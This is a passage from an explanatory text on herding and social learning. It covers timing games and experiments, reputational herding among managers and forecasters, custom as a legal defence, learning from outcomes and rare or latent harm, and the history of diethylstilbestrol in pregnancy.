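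A rough example shows why the calm can end so abruptly. A hundred firms serve a market that is equally likely to be healthy or failing, and each month every firm receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. Leaving is expensive, so a firm stays until it is at least 90 per cent sure that the market is failing, which it can be by the third month only if its first three signals are all bad. Nobody leaves in the first two months, whatever the state of the market. In the third month, about 34 firms leave if the market is failing and about three if it is healthy. When 34 leave, the other 66 have no doubt that the market is failing, and they leave in the fourth month.

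An outsider would see no sign of trouble until the third month, although the firms had received two hundred signals by then. The final exit is still based on strong evidence. The illustration leaves out the temptation to let others leave first, which would lengthen the quiet period. Murto and Välimäki included this temptation in *Experimentation and Observational Learning in a Market with Exit* and found that, in the end, almost all firms stay if and only if the market is good. But firms tend to stay too long in a bad market, and their profits fall well below what they would earn with full information.

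### What people do when they can wait

In *The Right Choice at the Right Time*, Sgroi (2000) tested the theory with 54 people in groups of nine. Each person drew two balls, putting the first back before drawing the second, from an urn in which two thirds of the balls matched the urn's colour. If both balls were the same colour, the urn was 80 per cent likely to be that colour, while one of each gave no information. Guessing the urn's colour correctly in the first minute earned £3.50, and the prize fell by 25p for each minute of delay.

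People with two matching balls should guess at once, since waiting a minute would cost them 20p on average and gain them only half a penny. For people with one of each, waiting costs 12.5p and gains 38.5p, so they should wait one minute and then follow the majority. The subjects did almost exactly this. Ninety per cent of guesses came in the predicted minute, and 99 per cent came no more than a minute late.

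Those who waited had no useful evidence of their own, so no evidence was lost when they copied others. Even with perfect play, the majority of first movers would be wrong in about 4 per cent of games, because several people can draw misleading balls. Some groups did herd on the wrong colour. When Sgroi told two of these groups the right answer, they waited longer in the next game. Their average delay beyond the best moment rose from 0.06 minutes to 0.44 in one group and 0.39 in the other. Groups that herded wrongly but were not told did not slow down. Two groups are little evidence, but if this reaction is general, it would make matters worse, because people who wait longer out of caution leave others with less to learn from.

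Sgroi's game was easy to solve. Ivanov, Levin and Peck (2012), in *Behavioral Biases in Endogenous-Timing Herding Games*, gave students a harder game that was closer to the two-firm example. An investment cost either 3.5 or 6.5 and returned 10 or nothing with equal probability. Each student had a signal that was right 70 per cent of the time. Students played in markets of two or ten, with a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows how many of those with good signals invested in the first round when everyone in the market faced the same cost.

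| Cost and market size | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| High cost, two people | 49% | 38% |
| High cost, ten people | 7% | 39% |
| Low cost, two people | 100% | 78% |
| Low cost, ten people | 75% | 79% |

The students went first just as often with nine others to watch as with one, although a careful player facing the high cost would nearly always wait in the larger market. Each time they went first there, they gave up about 28 cents in expected earnings, but they also gave the others more information than the theory predicts. In the high-cost market of ten, about 2.9 students invested in the first round when the investment was good and 1.5 when it was bad, compared with predictions of 0.5 and 0.2.

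Others then made too little use of this information. In that market, students who had good signals and had waited reached a 50% chance of investing only after five or six others had invested, although two would have been enough to justify it. In the earlier experiment with pairs, *Hindsight, Foresight, and Insight* (Ivanov, Levin and Peck, 2009) found that people invested more than the theory predicts and hardly changed their behaviour when the game changed. Ivanov, Levin and Peck concluded that people follow simple rules of thumb instead of calculating what waiting is worth.

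The paralysis and the stampede that the theory predicts should therefore both be milder among real people, at least among students playing for about $26. Trading experiments support the predicted order of moves. Park and Sgroi collected more than 2,000 trades in *Herding and Contrarianism in a Financial Trading Experiment with Endogenous Timing* and found that people with extreme information traded earliest, while those whose information could lead them to herd waited longest. Herding was again less common than the theory predicts.

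### How much evidence stands behind a rush

People wait too long when they have evidence of similar quality, can react to one another quickly and gain nothing by going first. A rush follows when someone's move outweighs what the others privately know, or when enough people have moved to settle the question. These two kinds of rush can look the same from outside, even though the evidence behind them is very different.

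| Model | What sets off the rush | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | The best-informed person acts | One signal, the most precise in the group |
| Grenadier | Two accurate investors go ahead | Two good signals |
| Gul and Lundholm | The person with the most extreme information acts | Nearly everything people know |
| Chamley and Gale, surge | A noticeable share of firms invest | Enough to be almost certain |
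| Chamley and Gale, collapse | Too few firms invest | Barely enough to tip the balance |
| Caplin and Leahy | A few firms abandon their routine | Private news that built up during the calm |

The number of people who join is a poor guide to this evidence, just as it is when people act in a fixed order. The number who acted before they could see the others, and the quality of their information, matter more.

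Collapses have the weakest support of all. In the two-firm example, both firms give up at an estimate of 53.5 per cent, just below the 54.5 per cent needed to invest. If the loss from a bad project then unexpectedly fell from 1.2 to 1.1, the threshold would drop to 52.4 per cent and both would find the project worthwhile again. A collapse is therefore fragile, like a cascade in a fixed order, and a small subsidy or modest good news could restart investment.

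## Why would someone copy the industry against their own information?

People in a cascade copy because it gives them the best chance of choosing correctly. Someone who decides for an employer has another motive, because employers judge the person as well as the decision and tend to forgive a mistake that the rest of the industry also made. Reputational herding means copying others to look competent or to share the blame if the choice fails.

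*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows how managers who care about their standing in the labour market can rationally ignore substantial private information and copy others. In the model, this copying is wasteful for society.

### Failing together and failing alone

Suppose two managers, Grace and Henry, decide in turn whether to invest in the same kind of project, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each manager is equally likely to be able or less able, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. An able manager's private signal is right 80 per cent of the time and a less able manager's is right 50 per cent of the time, so on average a manager's signal is right 65 per cent of the time. Future employers see both decisions, later learn whether the project was good, and then judge how able each manager is. Grace and Henry care only about that judgement.

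The model also assumes that able managers tend to be right or wrong together. In *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides, Moreno de Barreda (2011) explains that "smart agents observe a piece of the same truth". If that piece is misleading, it misleads all of them. Less able managers pick up unrelated noise. In the simplest version, two able managers always receive the same signal.

Grace decides first. She is most likely to look able if her choice turns out well, so she follows her signal, and everyone can infer that signal from her choice. If employers also infer Henry's signal from his decision, they will rate him as follows.

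| Outcome | Chance that Henry is able |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 65% |
| Henry was right and Grace was wrong | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Henry was wrong and Grace was right | 13% |

The two bottom rows compare Henry's reputation when he is wrong alone and when Grace is wrong too. In 400 hypothetical pairs of managers, 100 for each combination of abilities, Henry is wrong alone in 75. He is able in only 10 of those, because if Grace were able too, she would have been wrong with him. Both are wrong in 65 pairs, and Henry is able in 30 of those. A shared failure damages his reputation much less because it can mean that two able people saw the same misleading evidence.

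Now suppose Grace has invested and Henry's signal is bad. The two signals cancel, leaving the project equally likely to be good or bad. If Henry follows his own signal, he is equally likely to be the only one who is right or the only one who is wrong, and his expected rating is 33 per cent. If he invests and employers assume that his signal agreed with Grace's, his expected rating is 56 per cent, so he copies her.

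Employers can also work out that Henry would copy Grace whatever his signal. Once they do, they learn nothing about him from his decision and leave his rating at 50 per cent. That is still better than the 33 per cent he would get by disagreeing, so he keeps copying.

If a fraction θ of managers are able, a manager who openly disagrees with a colleague has an expected rating of

P(able, after disagreeing) = θ / (1 + θ)

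A manager's rating after disagreeing with a colleague is always below θ, the share of managers who are able. If nine managers in ten are able, disagreeing cuts the rating from 90 to 47 per cent, but if only one in ten is, the rating falls from 10 to 9 per cent. Disagreeing therefore lowers a manager's rating most in a highly regarded profession, because people expect its members to agree.

### How this differs from a cascade

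Henry is only second in line, but reputational herding can start with him because it requires only one earlier person to copy. In the village, nobody ignored their own signal until the third farmer.

Copying also helps the copier's career at the expense of the people whose money is invested. Suppose, as with the two firms, that a good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 1.2. When Grace's and Henry's signals conflict, investing loses 0.1 on average. Investors who could see both signals would turn the project down, but Henry puts their money into it because Grace invested.

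Bad public news may not stop Henry from copying Grace either, so a reputational herd can be much less fragile than a cascade. Suppose that after Grace invests, everyone sees a bad report on the project that is as reliable as one manager's signal. News of that strength would break a cascade in the village. With Henry's own bad signal, it leaves only a 35 per cent chance that the project is good. But he still expects a rating of 53 per cent if he invests and employers take his signal to match Grace's, compared with 39 per cent if he doesn't invest. He would have reason not to invest only if the chance that the project is good fell below about 12 per cent, which would take news worth more than three private signals.

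### When able people need not think alike

Scharfstein and Stein believed that this kind of herding depended on able managers making the same mistakes. If the signals in the example were independent, Henry's rating would be 62 per cent after a right decision and 29 per cent after a wrong one, whatever Grace did. With the project equally likely to succeed or fail, he would gain nothing by copying her.

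Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, that this conclusion holds only when the starting odds make a signal uninformative about its owner's ability. In the example, those odds are exactly even. Suppose instead that the project starts with a 52 per cent chance of being good. Grace's good signal and Henry's bad one cancel out, leaving the chance at 52 per cent. Henry is slightly more likely to look right if he invests, so he copies Grace even though their signals are independent. His investors still lose on average, because the project needs a 54.5 per cent chance of success to break even.

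When managers' signals are independent, herding works much as it does in a cascade. Earlier decisions make one answer more likely, until a manager does best by claiming to have the signal that supports it. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that a long enough line of managers with ordinary two-valued signals always ends this way, whatever the starting odds. If their signals share mistakes, managers have a second reason to herd, because disagreement itself looks bad. Herding can't last without this second reason when signals are unbounded, because managers with strong evidence would keep breaking from the herd.

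Career concerns can also preserve information that a cascade would hide. Suppose signals are independent, the odds are exactly even and a bad project loses only 0.8. An owner who had seen Grace invest would invest regardless of their own signal, because even odds are good enough to justify investing. A manager who cares only about reputation is indifferent between investing and not, so they may as well follow their own signal, and later managers can learn from the decision.

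People who already know something about their own ability are less likely to copy others. Suppose Henry has private reason to think he is more likely than the average manager to be able. If able managers always get the same signal, he is willing to contradict Grace once he puts his chance of being able above 67 per cent. If their signals are independent, 55 per cent is enough. But disagreement then becomes a sign of confidence, and some managers who lack that confidence imitate it. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that these managers contradict their predecessors too often, which also wastes information.

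### Why average managers avoid better methods

A manager may stick with the industry standard even when everyone knows something better exists. *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (Zwiebel, 1995) explains that managers are easier to judge when they all do the same thing. If many firms use a method, an employer can compare one manager's results with the others' and allow for bad luck that hit them all, but the employer has no such benchmark for a manager who tries a new method.

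Suppose a firm dismisses any manager whose ability it rates below 40 out of 100. With the standard method, its rating is always within 5 points of the manager's true ability. With the new method, it can be off by up to 20 points in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely.

- A manager whose true ability is 50 is safe with the standard method, but has a 25 per cent chance of dismissal with the new one.
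- A manager at 70 is safe either way and can afford to choose the better method.
- A manager at 35 faces certain dismissal with the standard method and has about a 38 per cent chance of surviving with the new one.

In Zwiebel's model, too, managers of very high or very low ability are more likely to innovate than average ones, so an outsider who sees one firm depart from common practice cannot tell whether its manager is unusually good or has little to lose.

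Managers can be cautious even with no peers to copy. Stratton (2026), in *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance*, considers an employer who can see a manager's performance when courts and other employers cannot. Unexpected success then brings a small raise, while unexpected failure brings a large pay cut, so managers avoid risky actions even if they don't mind risk. Brandenburger and Polak showed that managers who care about the current share price may do what the stock market expects, even when their own better information favours something else. In their comparison, this wastes more information than herding among profit-maximising firms.

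### Young fund managers who stay close to the average

Reputational herding should be most common among people whose abilities are still in doubt. In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) tested this on 453 managers of American share funds between 1992 and 1994. In an average year, 15.5 per cent of them lost their fund and either left the business or ended up managing less money.

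Chevalier and Ellison measured how much each manager's mix of industries differed from that of similar funds. They estimated how a more unusual mix changed the chance of dismissal among managers with equally good returns. The table shows the change in that chance, in percentage points, for a mix one standard deviation further from the average.

| Manager's age | Fund trailed the market | Fund beat the market |
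|---|---|---|
| 35 | +4.5 | +2.0 |
| 45 | +2.7 | +0.4 |

Only the increases for funds that trailed the market are statistically significant. They match the prediction that failing alone hurts a manager's career more than failing alongside others. Taking an unusual level of risk had a similar effect for the younger managers, raising their chance of dismissal after a poor year by 5.5 percentage points.

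Younger managers also behaved more conventionally. Across 1,835 manager-years, a manager ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11 per cent closer to the norm. Their exposure to market movements was 11 per cent closer, and their level of other risk was 12 per cent closer.

Shared information cannot easily explain the dismissals, because the managers being compared had similar results. But employers may have had reasons other than doubts about ability. A company that sells a "growth fund" has promised its customers a certain style, and they may object if the manager departs from it. Chevalier and Ellison mention Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund until 1996. The press had criticised his large holding of technology stocks in 1995, even though the fund beat 80 per cent of growth funds that year.

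The evidence on portfolios is weaker. Younger managers might choose similar shares because they rely on the same published research, or because their employers give them less freedom. The dismissals are unlikely to have produced the age difference, since removing bold young managers would leave a more conventional group of older ones. But the data do not show what managers privately believed, so they cannot prove that anyone bought a share against their own judgment.

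Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, use the term "spurious herding" for cases where people act alike because they have the same information. They warn that it can be difficult or even impossible to tell this from deliberate copying, because so many things can affect an investment decision.

### Analysts who keep near the consensus

Stock analysts forecast company earnings, and anyone can later check how accurate they were. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even after the study controlled for accuracy. Chevalier and Ellison, discussing this work, note that younger analysts kept closer to the consensus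 and tended to publish after their older colleagues.

As with the fund managers, the pattern of dismissals is better evidence of a career motive than the similarity of the forecasts is. A beginner who publishes late has more forecasts to learn from and less private information to add, so a forecast near the consensus may be their honest best guess.

Clement and Tse later found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a large brokerage. The size of a revision was more closely related to the remaining error when analysts moved towards the herd than when they made bold forecasts. Clement and Tse concluded that bold forecasts contain more of analysts' private information.

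This shows that investors learn less from forecasts that follow the herd, but it doesn't show why analysts make such forecasts. An analyst who hides private information and an analyst who has none will both produce conventional and rather inaccurate forecasts. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what analysts believed before they published, as experimenters can when they assign the private signals.

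### Forecasters who want to stand out

Career concerns can also push people away from the crowd. In a model by Prendergast and Stole, managers know how good their own information is, and young ones act too boldly to seem sure of themselves. Older ones change their minds too little, because a change suggests they were wrong before. The younger managers Chevalier and Ellison studied did not fit this pattern, perhaps because they did not yet know how good they were.

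Economic forecasters have a simpler reason to be different, since newspapers and newsletters celebrate whoever comes closest. The publisher of *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly collection of forecasts, holds an annual dinner for the winner. Laster, Bennett and Geoum's *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* models forecasters who all have the same information but whose employers pay them for publicity as well as accuracy. If several people make the winning forecast, they share the publicity.

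Suppose a hundred forecasters agree that next year's growth has a 40 per cent chance of being 2 per cent, a 20 per cent chance each of being 1 or 3 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance each of being 0 or 4 per cent. If they care only about accuracy, they all predict 2 per cent. If they care only about publicity, 40 predict 2 per cent, 20 predict 1, 20 predict 3, 10 predict 0 and 10 predict 4. Everyone then expects the same share of the publicity, and nobody gains by switching. To an onlooker they would seem to disagree widely, though they all hold the same beliefs.

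Laster and colleagues tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms made between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who benefit most from publicity, differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points on average. Economists at industrial corporations, who mainly advise their own management, differed by 0.37 points. Over the whole period, the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, so most forecasters could have improved their accuracy by copying it.

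Employer type explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far forecasts strayed. Independent firms may also use less conventional methods or attract less conventional people. But if forecasters had aimed only for accuracy, it would be hard to explain why so many were repeatedly less accurate than a number they could have looked up.

Age has the same effect on forecasters as on fund managers. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they grew older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), the study covered 118 economists and 15 economic models in *Business Week*'s annual survey from 1971 to 1992. For every ten years of experience, forecasts of national output growth moved another 0.22 points away from the consensus,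 a large shift for a figure that is often 2 or 3 per cent.

Better private information cannot easily explain why the forecasts became both more unusual and less accurate. But the change may have had little to do with age. The forecasts of economists who stayed with one employer hardly changed in this respect, while those of the 11 who founded firms named after themselves became much more radical. These founders may have wanted publicity, though people with unorthodox views may also be more inclined to start their own firms.

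*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) used survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and contradicted Lamont's results. The paper suggests that a difference between the two surveys' methods can explain both sets of findings. Anonymity is a plausible candidate, because *Business Week* printed forecasters' names, whereas the Philadelphia survey identifies them only by number. Forecasters whose names aren't published have little reason to stray from their honest estimates to attract publicity.

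Reputation, then, can make people copy more or less. People stay close to the crowd if they could lose their job for failing alone, and move away from it if succeeding alone could win them customers. In both cases, their choices are a poor guide to what they privately know.

### Following custom as a defence in court

The law can create the same incentive as the labour market. Someone who causes harm is negligent if they failed to take reasonable care, and a defendant can often point out that everyone else in the trade takes the same precautions. If courts accept this as a complete defence, people can avoid the risk of paying damages by doing what the rest of the trade does.

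American courts generally treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned the tugs to seek shelter, but neither had a working receiver, and most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but held that an industry could not set its own legal standard.

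Medicine was traditionally the main exception. In a malpractice case, the court asked whether the doctor had done what competent doctors customarily did, and other doctors testified about the custom. A doctor who had followed it was normally not held liable, even if the custom was poor. The usual justification is that judges and juries know too little medicine to second-guess a whole profession.

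Courts have sometimes refused to defer to professional custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held two eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman in her early thirties a simple pressure test for glaucoma. The profession did not routinely test people under 40, because the disease is rare at that age. Several other states have since moved towards asking what a reasonable doctor would do, treating custom as evidence.

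If following custom is a complete defence against malpractice claims, it can discourage a doctor from using a better treatment. Suppose the customary treatment harms 15 patients in a hundred and a new one harms 10. Suppose also that doctors who follow custom never lose a lawsuit, while those who depart from it lose one for half the patients harmed. A doctor would then lose five lawsuits per hundred patients with the new treatment and none with the old. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would choose the old treatment and harm five more patients in every hundred. To remove the old treatment's legal advantage, courts would have to find against doctors who followed custom in a third of the cases where patients were harmed. Doctors also care about their patients, and this example doesn't show how far imitation explains the treatments they adopt.

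Legal protection also makes custom less useful as evidence. A hundred hospitals' agreement on a precaution would be strong support for it if each had chosen it on its merits. But if only two had done so and the other ninety-eight had followed for fear of lawsuits, a court that counted all hundred would make the same error as the naive farmers who counted copied choices as fresh evidence. The rule in *The T.J. Hooper* lets a court ask how a custom arose. It can ask this about a tug owner or about an AI developer whose safety framework (its published plan for limiting severe risks) resembles everyone else's.

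## Does seeing outcomes correct the error?

Results can correct a cascade because they go on adding evidence after choices have stopped doing so.

Suppose two early adoptions have started a cascade on the new seed, in a village where signals are right 70 per cent of the time. From then on, everyone sees each harvest before the next farmer chooses. The new seed gives a good harvest 60 per cent of the time if it is the better seed and 40 per cent if it is the worse. Each good harvest multiplies the odds that it is the better seed by 1.5, and each bad one divides them by 1.5. Once bad harvests outnumber good ones by three, a farmer with a bad signal rejects the seed and the cascade breaks. Bad harvests are certain to gain this lead eventually if the seed is worse, after 15 harvests on average, but have only a 30 per cent chance of ever gaining it if the seed is better.

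A cascade of rejection doesn't correct itself in this way. If the new seed is better, Ann and Bob still both get bad signals 9 per cent of the time, and everyone then plants the old seed. Farmers learn nothing about the new seed from the old seed's harvests, so the mistake can last for ever.

### The option that nobody tries

Cao, Han and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Taking the road less traveled by*, showed that crowds can settle on the worse option even when everyone sees all past choices and the resulting payoffs. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a simple example. Option a pays either 1 or −1, option b pays either 2 or −2, and one trial of an option reveals its value to everyone. If the first person tries a and it pays 1, a later person whose own evidence makes b 70 per cent likely to pay 2 expects only 0.8 from b, so they take the certain 1. If nobody's evidence makes them more than 75 per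 cent sure that b pays 2, nobody ever tries it, even if it would have paid 2. Had a paid −1, the next person would probably have tried b, so a moderate success can do more to prevent learning than a failure.

Results usually vary from person to person, which gives a crowd more chances to change its mind. The working-paper version of *Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002) gives an example in which two projects are both good, but Y succeeds 80 per cent of the time and Z only 70 per cent. The first person gets a misleadingly bad signal about Y, chooses Z and succeeds. The second person can infer that signal, which cancels even a good signal of their own, so they choose Z either way. Everyone after them also chooses Z as long as its successes outnumber its failures. There is a 57 per cent chance that the successes always stay ahead, in which case the crowd learns exactly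 how good Z is but never finds out about Y.

Seeing results can even make a crowd less accurate. In another of their examples, project Y pays either nothing or slightly more than 2, while project Z pays either slightly more or slightly less than 1. People have signals about Y only. Suppose the first person has a bad signal and chooses Z, and everyone sees that it pays slightly more than 1. That is enough to make a second person with a good signal about Y choose Z too, so a cascade begins after one signal. Without the news about Z, the second person would have followed their own signal. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time, the crowd ends up on the wrong project 27.3 per cent of the time when Z's payoff is visible and 24.7 per cent when it isn't. Delaying the news by one person brings the figure back to 24.7 per cent.

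Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a similar result for online reviews. More precise reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely, because a favourable review of one product stops people from trying another. This problem doesn't arise when customers have very different tastes, since somebody always has a reason to buy the less popular product.

### Asking around

Word of mouth can work better than a complete public record. *Word-of-mouth learning* (Banerjee and Fudenberg, 2004) models a large population in which each newcomer asks a few people at random which of two options they chose and how satisfied they are. If newcomers ask at least two people and the answers are at all informative, everyone eventually makes the same choice. That choice is the right one if, also, some reports are strong enough to outweigh people's starting beliefs and people know how popular each option would have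 been at the start if it were the better one.

The proof starts from the fact that a newcomer who copies the first person they ask does as well, on average, as the existing population. Newcomers can do better by also using the reports of satisfaction, so the average keeps rising. The reports matter most to people who hear about both options. If only one person in ten uses the better option, 18 per cent of newcomers who ask two people will hear from one user of each. In a standard cascade everyone sees the same lopsided history, so nobody gets such a balanced sample.

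Asking only one person isn't enough, because each newcomer may then do best to copy that person, and the population stops improving. The population still reaches the right choice if satisfied people talk more than dissatisfied people, but it may drift away from that choice if dissatisfied people talk more.

This optimistic result differs from that of Cao and colleagues partly because the options in Banerjee and Fudenberg's model are linked, so a bad enough report about one is evidence that the other is better. When the two options' values are unrelated, as with projects Y and Z, people who are happy with one have learned nothing about the other.

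### Results without the choices behind them

Sometimes people see results but not what produced them. A farmer can see a neighbour's crop more easily than the amount of fertiliser used on it. Wolitzky (2018), in *Learning from Others’ Outcomes*, showed that people in this position may never learn whether they can safely do less of something.

Suppose a maize crop fails 10 per cent of the time with a full teaspoon of fertiliser per plant. With half a teaspoon, it fails 20 per cent of the time on suitable soil and 30 per cent on unsuitable soil. The saving on fertiliser justifies a failure rate of 20 per cent but not 30. If everyone made the right choice, farmers on suitable soil would use half a teaspoon and lose 20 per cent of their crops, while those on unsuitable soil would use a full teaspoon and lose 10 per cent. A failed crop would then be a sign that the neighbours were right to use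 less fertiliser.

But the first farmers don't know which soil they have, so they cut back about equally often on both kinds. At that stage, a failed crop is a sign that cutting back is a mistake. To reach the right outcome, the population would have to pass through a point where crops fail equally often on both soils. For example, if 80 per cent of farmers cut back on suitable soil and 40 per cent on unsuitable soil, 18 per cent of crops fail on each. Newcomers learn nothing from the failures there, however many crops they see, so they act on their starting beliefs and push the population back. So if every farmer on suitable soil cuts back, at least half of those on unsuitable soil must be doing so too.

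Wolitzky calls this a cost-saving innovation and distinguishes it from an outcome-improving one, such as a new maize variety that may raise yields. People who see enough results adopt outcome-improving innovations correctly. Giving up a precaution such as a vaccine is a cost-saving innovation, so a general record of good or bad results is least useful for deciding whether to keep a precaution.

Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026), in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes*, studied people who choose one at a time and see the results of everyone before them, but not the choices. Results can then become uninformative through confounding, in which people's choices offset the difference between states of the world, so that a result is equally likely whichever state is true.

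In match confounding, a good result is more likely when the choice suits the state. Suppose each of two planting techniques suits one type of soil, and nobody knows which type the village has. The right technique succeeds three times in four and the wrong one once in four. If both soils seem equally likely, and farmers' own evidence leads 70 per cent of them to the right technique, then

P(success) = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6

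The success rate is 60 per cent on either soil, so each new harvest leaves beliefs at even odds. The village's beliefs can stay there permanently, with three farmers in ten using the wrong technique.

In oppositional confounding, the underlying state and people's response to it push results in opposite directions. Suppose a disease is either mild or highly infectious, and vaccination is worthwhile only if it is highly infectious. An unvaccinated child has an 80 per cent chance of catching the mild form and a 90 per cent chance of catching the infectious one. Vaccination lowers these chances to 10 and 20 per cent. If 43 per cent of parents vaccinate when the disease is mild and 57 per cent when it is infectious, about half of all children fall ill in both cases, so a parent who sees only how many children are ill cannot tell which form it is.

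Accurate private evidence makes both problems worse. When people have little evidence of their own, they all respond alike to the public record, so an onlooker can work out what they chose and learn from the result. When they have good private evidence, their choices are harder to predict. In Danenberg and Wolitzky's soil example, the village almost always learns the truth if no farmer's own evidence can make them more than about 70 per cent sure. If some farmers' evidence is slightly stronger than that, the village can get stuck with only 60 per cent choosing correctly. The share rises again when the evidence is much better, because farmers no longer need to learn from one another.

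When people see choices, strong private signals break cascades, so their effect here is the reverse. Better private signals also helped in Wolitzky's 2018 model, because a well-informed first generation starts on the right side of the barrier. The two models differ in whether people see a random sample from a large population or a full sequence of results, and Danenberg and Wolitzky advise care in deciding which fits a real case. The problem in their model disappears in most cases with more than two possible results. It also disappears if people can see which choice led to each result.

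### Harm that is rare or late

Even people who see every choice and every result may have too little evidence to detect an uncommon harm. If a practice does harm with probability q, the chance of seeing none in n independent uses is (1 − q)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of q that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, known as the 95 per cent upper bound:

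upper bound ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 uses without harm, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the risk is about 0.3 per cent. If a million people then adopt the practice, about 3,000 of them could be harmed, and that would still be consistent with the clean record. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular adverse event.

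A record without harm can also be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose someone thinks a practice is equally likely to be harmless or to hurt one user in 1,000. Even if it is harmful, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 1,000 users will be hurt. After seeing 1,000 unhurt users, that person should therefore still think there is a 27 per cent chance that the practice is harmful. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long.

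The length of time matters because of latent harm, which is damage that a practice has already set in motion but that nobody can yet see. Suppose total exposure to a practice doubles every year and harm takes five years to appear. The share of exposure old enough to show harm is

1/2⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent

If there have been 32,000 uses, only 1,000 are old enough to reveal this harm. Someone who counted all 32,000 would put the upper bound on the rate of harm at 0.009 per cent, when it should be 0.3 per cent. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, about three of the 96 people who would eventually be injured would have visible injuries by then. Faster adoption increases the number of recorded uses without providing more information about the harm. If the harm took 20 years to appear, fewer than one use in a million would be old enough to reveal it.

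The rule of three also assumes that each use is a separate test. Suppose a thousand farmers plant the same seed, which fails completely in a wet summer and does well in a dry one. After one dry summer they have a thousand good harvests but only one observation of the weather, which is compatible with almost any frequency of wet summers. Even after ten dry summers in a row and 10,000 good harvests, the upper bound on the yearly chance of a wet summer is still 26 per cent.

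Many adopters of one design may provide only a few independent trials of it, because they share its flaws and may all meet the conditions that expose those flaws at the same time. Copying makes this more common by reducing the variety of designs in use. A cascade can therefore reduce what people can learn from results as well as from each other's choices.

### Diethylstilbestrol in pregnancy

Doctors gave millions of pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that did not work and whose most serious harm took about twenty years to appear. The British chemist Charles Dodds and colleagues created DES, a synthetic version of the hormone oestrogen, in 1938. Ibarreta and Swan's *The DES story* describes how it spread. It was cheap and unpatented, and companies sold it under more than 200 brand names. Two Harvard physicians, George and Olive Smith, promoted it in the 1940s because they mistook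 falling oestrogen, which is a consequence of a failing pregnancy, for a cause of miscarriage.

The Smiths reported fewer miscarriages among women who took DES, but their study was not blind and its comparison group was not chosen at random, according to *Maternal exposure to diethylstilbestrol during pregnancy and increased breast cancer risk*. Other doctors also lacked a sound comparison. Suppose 80 of every 100 threatened pregnancies would have gone to term without treatment. A doctor who gave DES to all 100 women would see 80 healthy babies even if the drug did nothing, and would have no untreated women to compare them with. Advertisements claimed a 96 per cent success rate for DES combined with vitamins, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018).

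The dates below come mainly from these two histories.

| Date | What doctors could see | What was still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1938–1947 | Tumours in laboratory animals; favourable reports from poorly controlled studies | Whether DES prevented miscarriages |
| 1953 | A large randomised trial that found no benefit | Cancer in daughters, the oldest of whom were not yet teenagers |
| 1966–1969 | A few young women with a very rare vaginal cancer | What they had in common |
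| 1971 | A strong link between the cancer and DES | Most of the damage to daughters' fertility |
| 1978 | A reanalysis of the 1953 trial, showing that DES had increased the problems it was meant to prevent | Effects on exposed women in later life |

William Dieckmann of the University of Chicago led the 1953 trial, which randomly gave women DES or a dummy pill and found "no beneficial effect whatsoever" on miscarriage. Ibarreta and Swan point out that the methods used in the 1978 reanalysis already existed in 1953. Anyone applying them then could have found that the drug was doing harm, without waiting for the women's daughters to grow up.

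The trial had some effect. HEEDS's *Early 1950s* reports that sales fell after peaking in 1953. Yet about 25,000 pregnant women a year still received DES between 1960 and 1970, based on figures in *Revisiting Estrogen for the Treatment of Endocrine-Resistant Breast Cancer*. If a cascade alone had sustained the practice, such strong public evidence should have ended it quickly, so other forces evidently kept it going. Manufacturers advertised DES for all pregnancies, the theory behind it remained popular, and patients asked for it. Two doctors who found it ineffective wrote in 1952 that it took "a courageous physician to refuse this medication".

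Nobody could have learned about the cancer from the results available in 1953. The eight patients in the 1971 report by Arthur Herbst and colleagues were between 15 and 22 years old. Seven of their mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. UChicago Medicine says one of the 32 mothers had, but chance is a very unlikely explanation either way.

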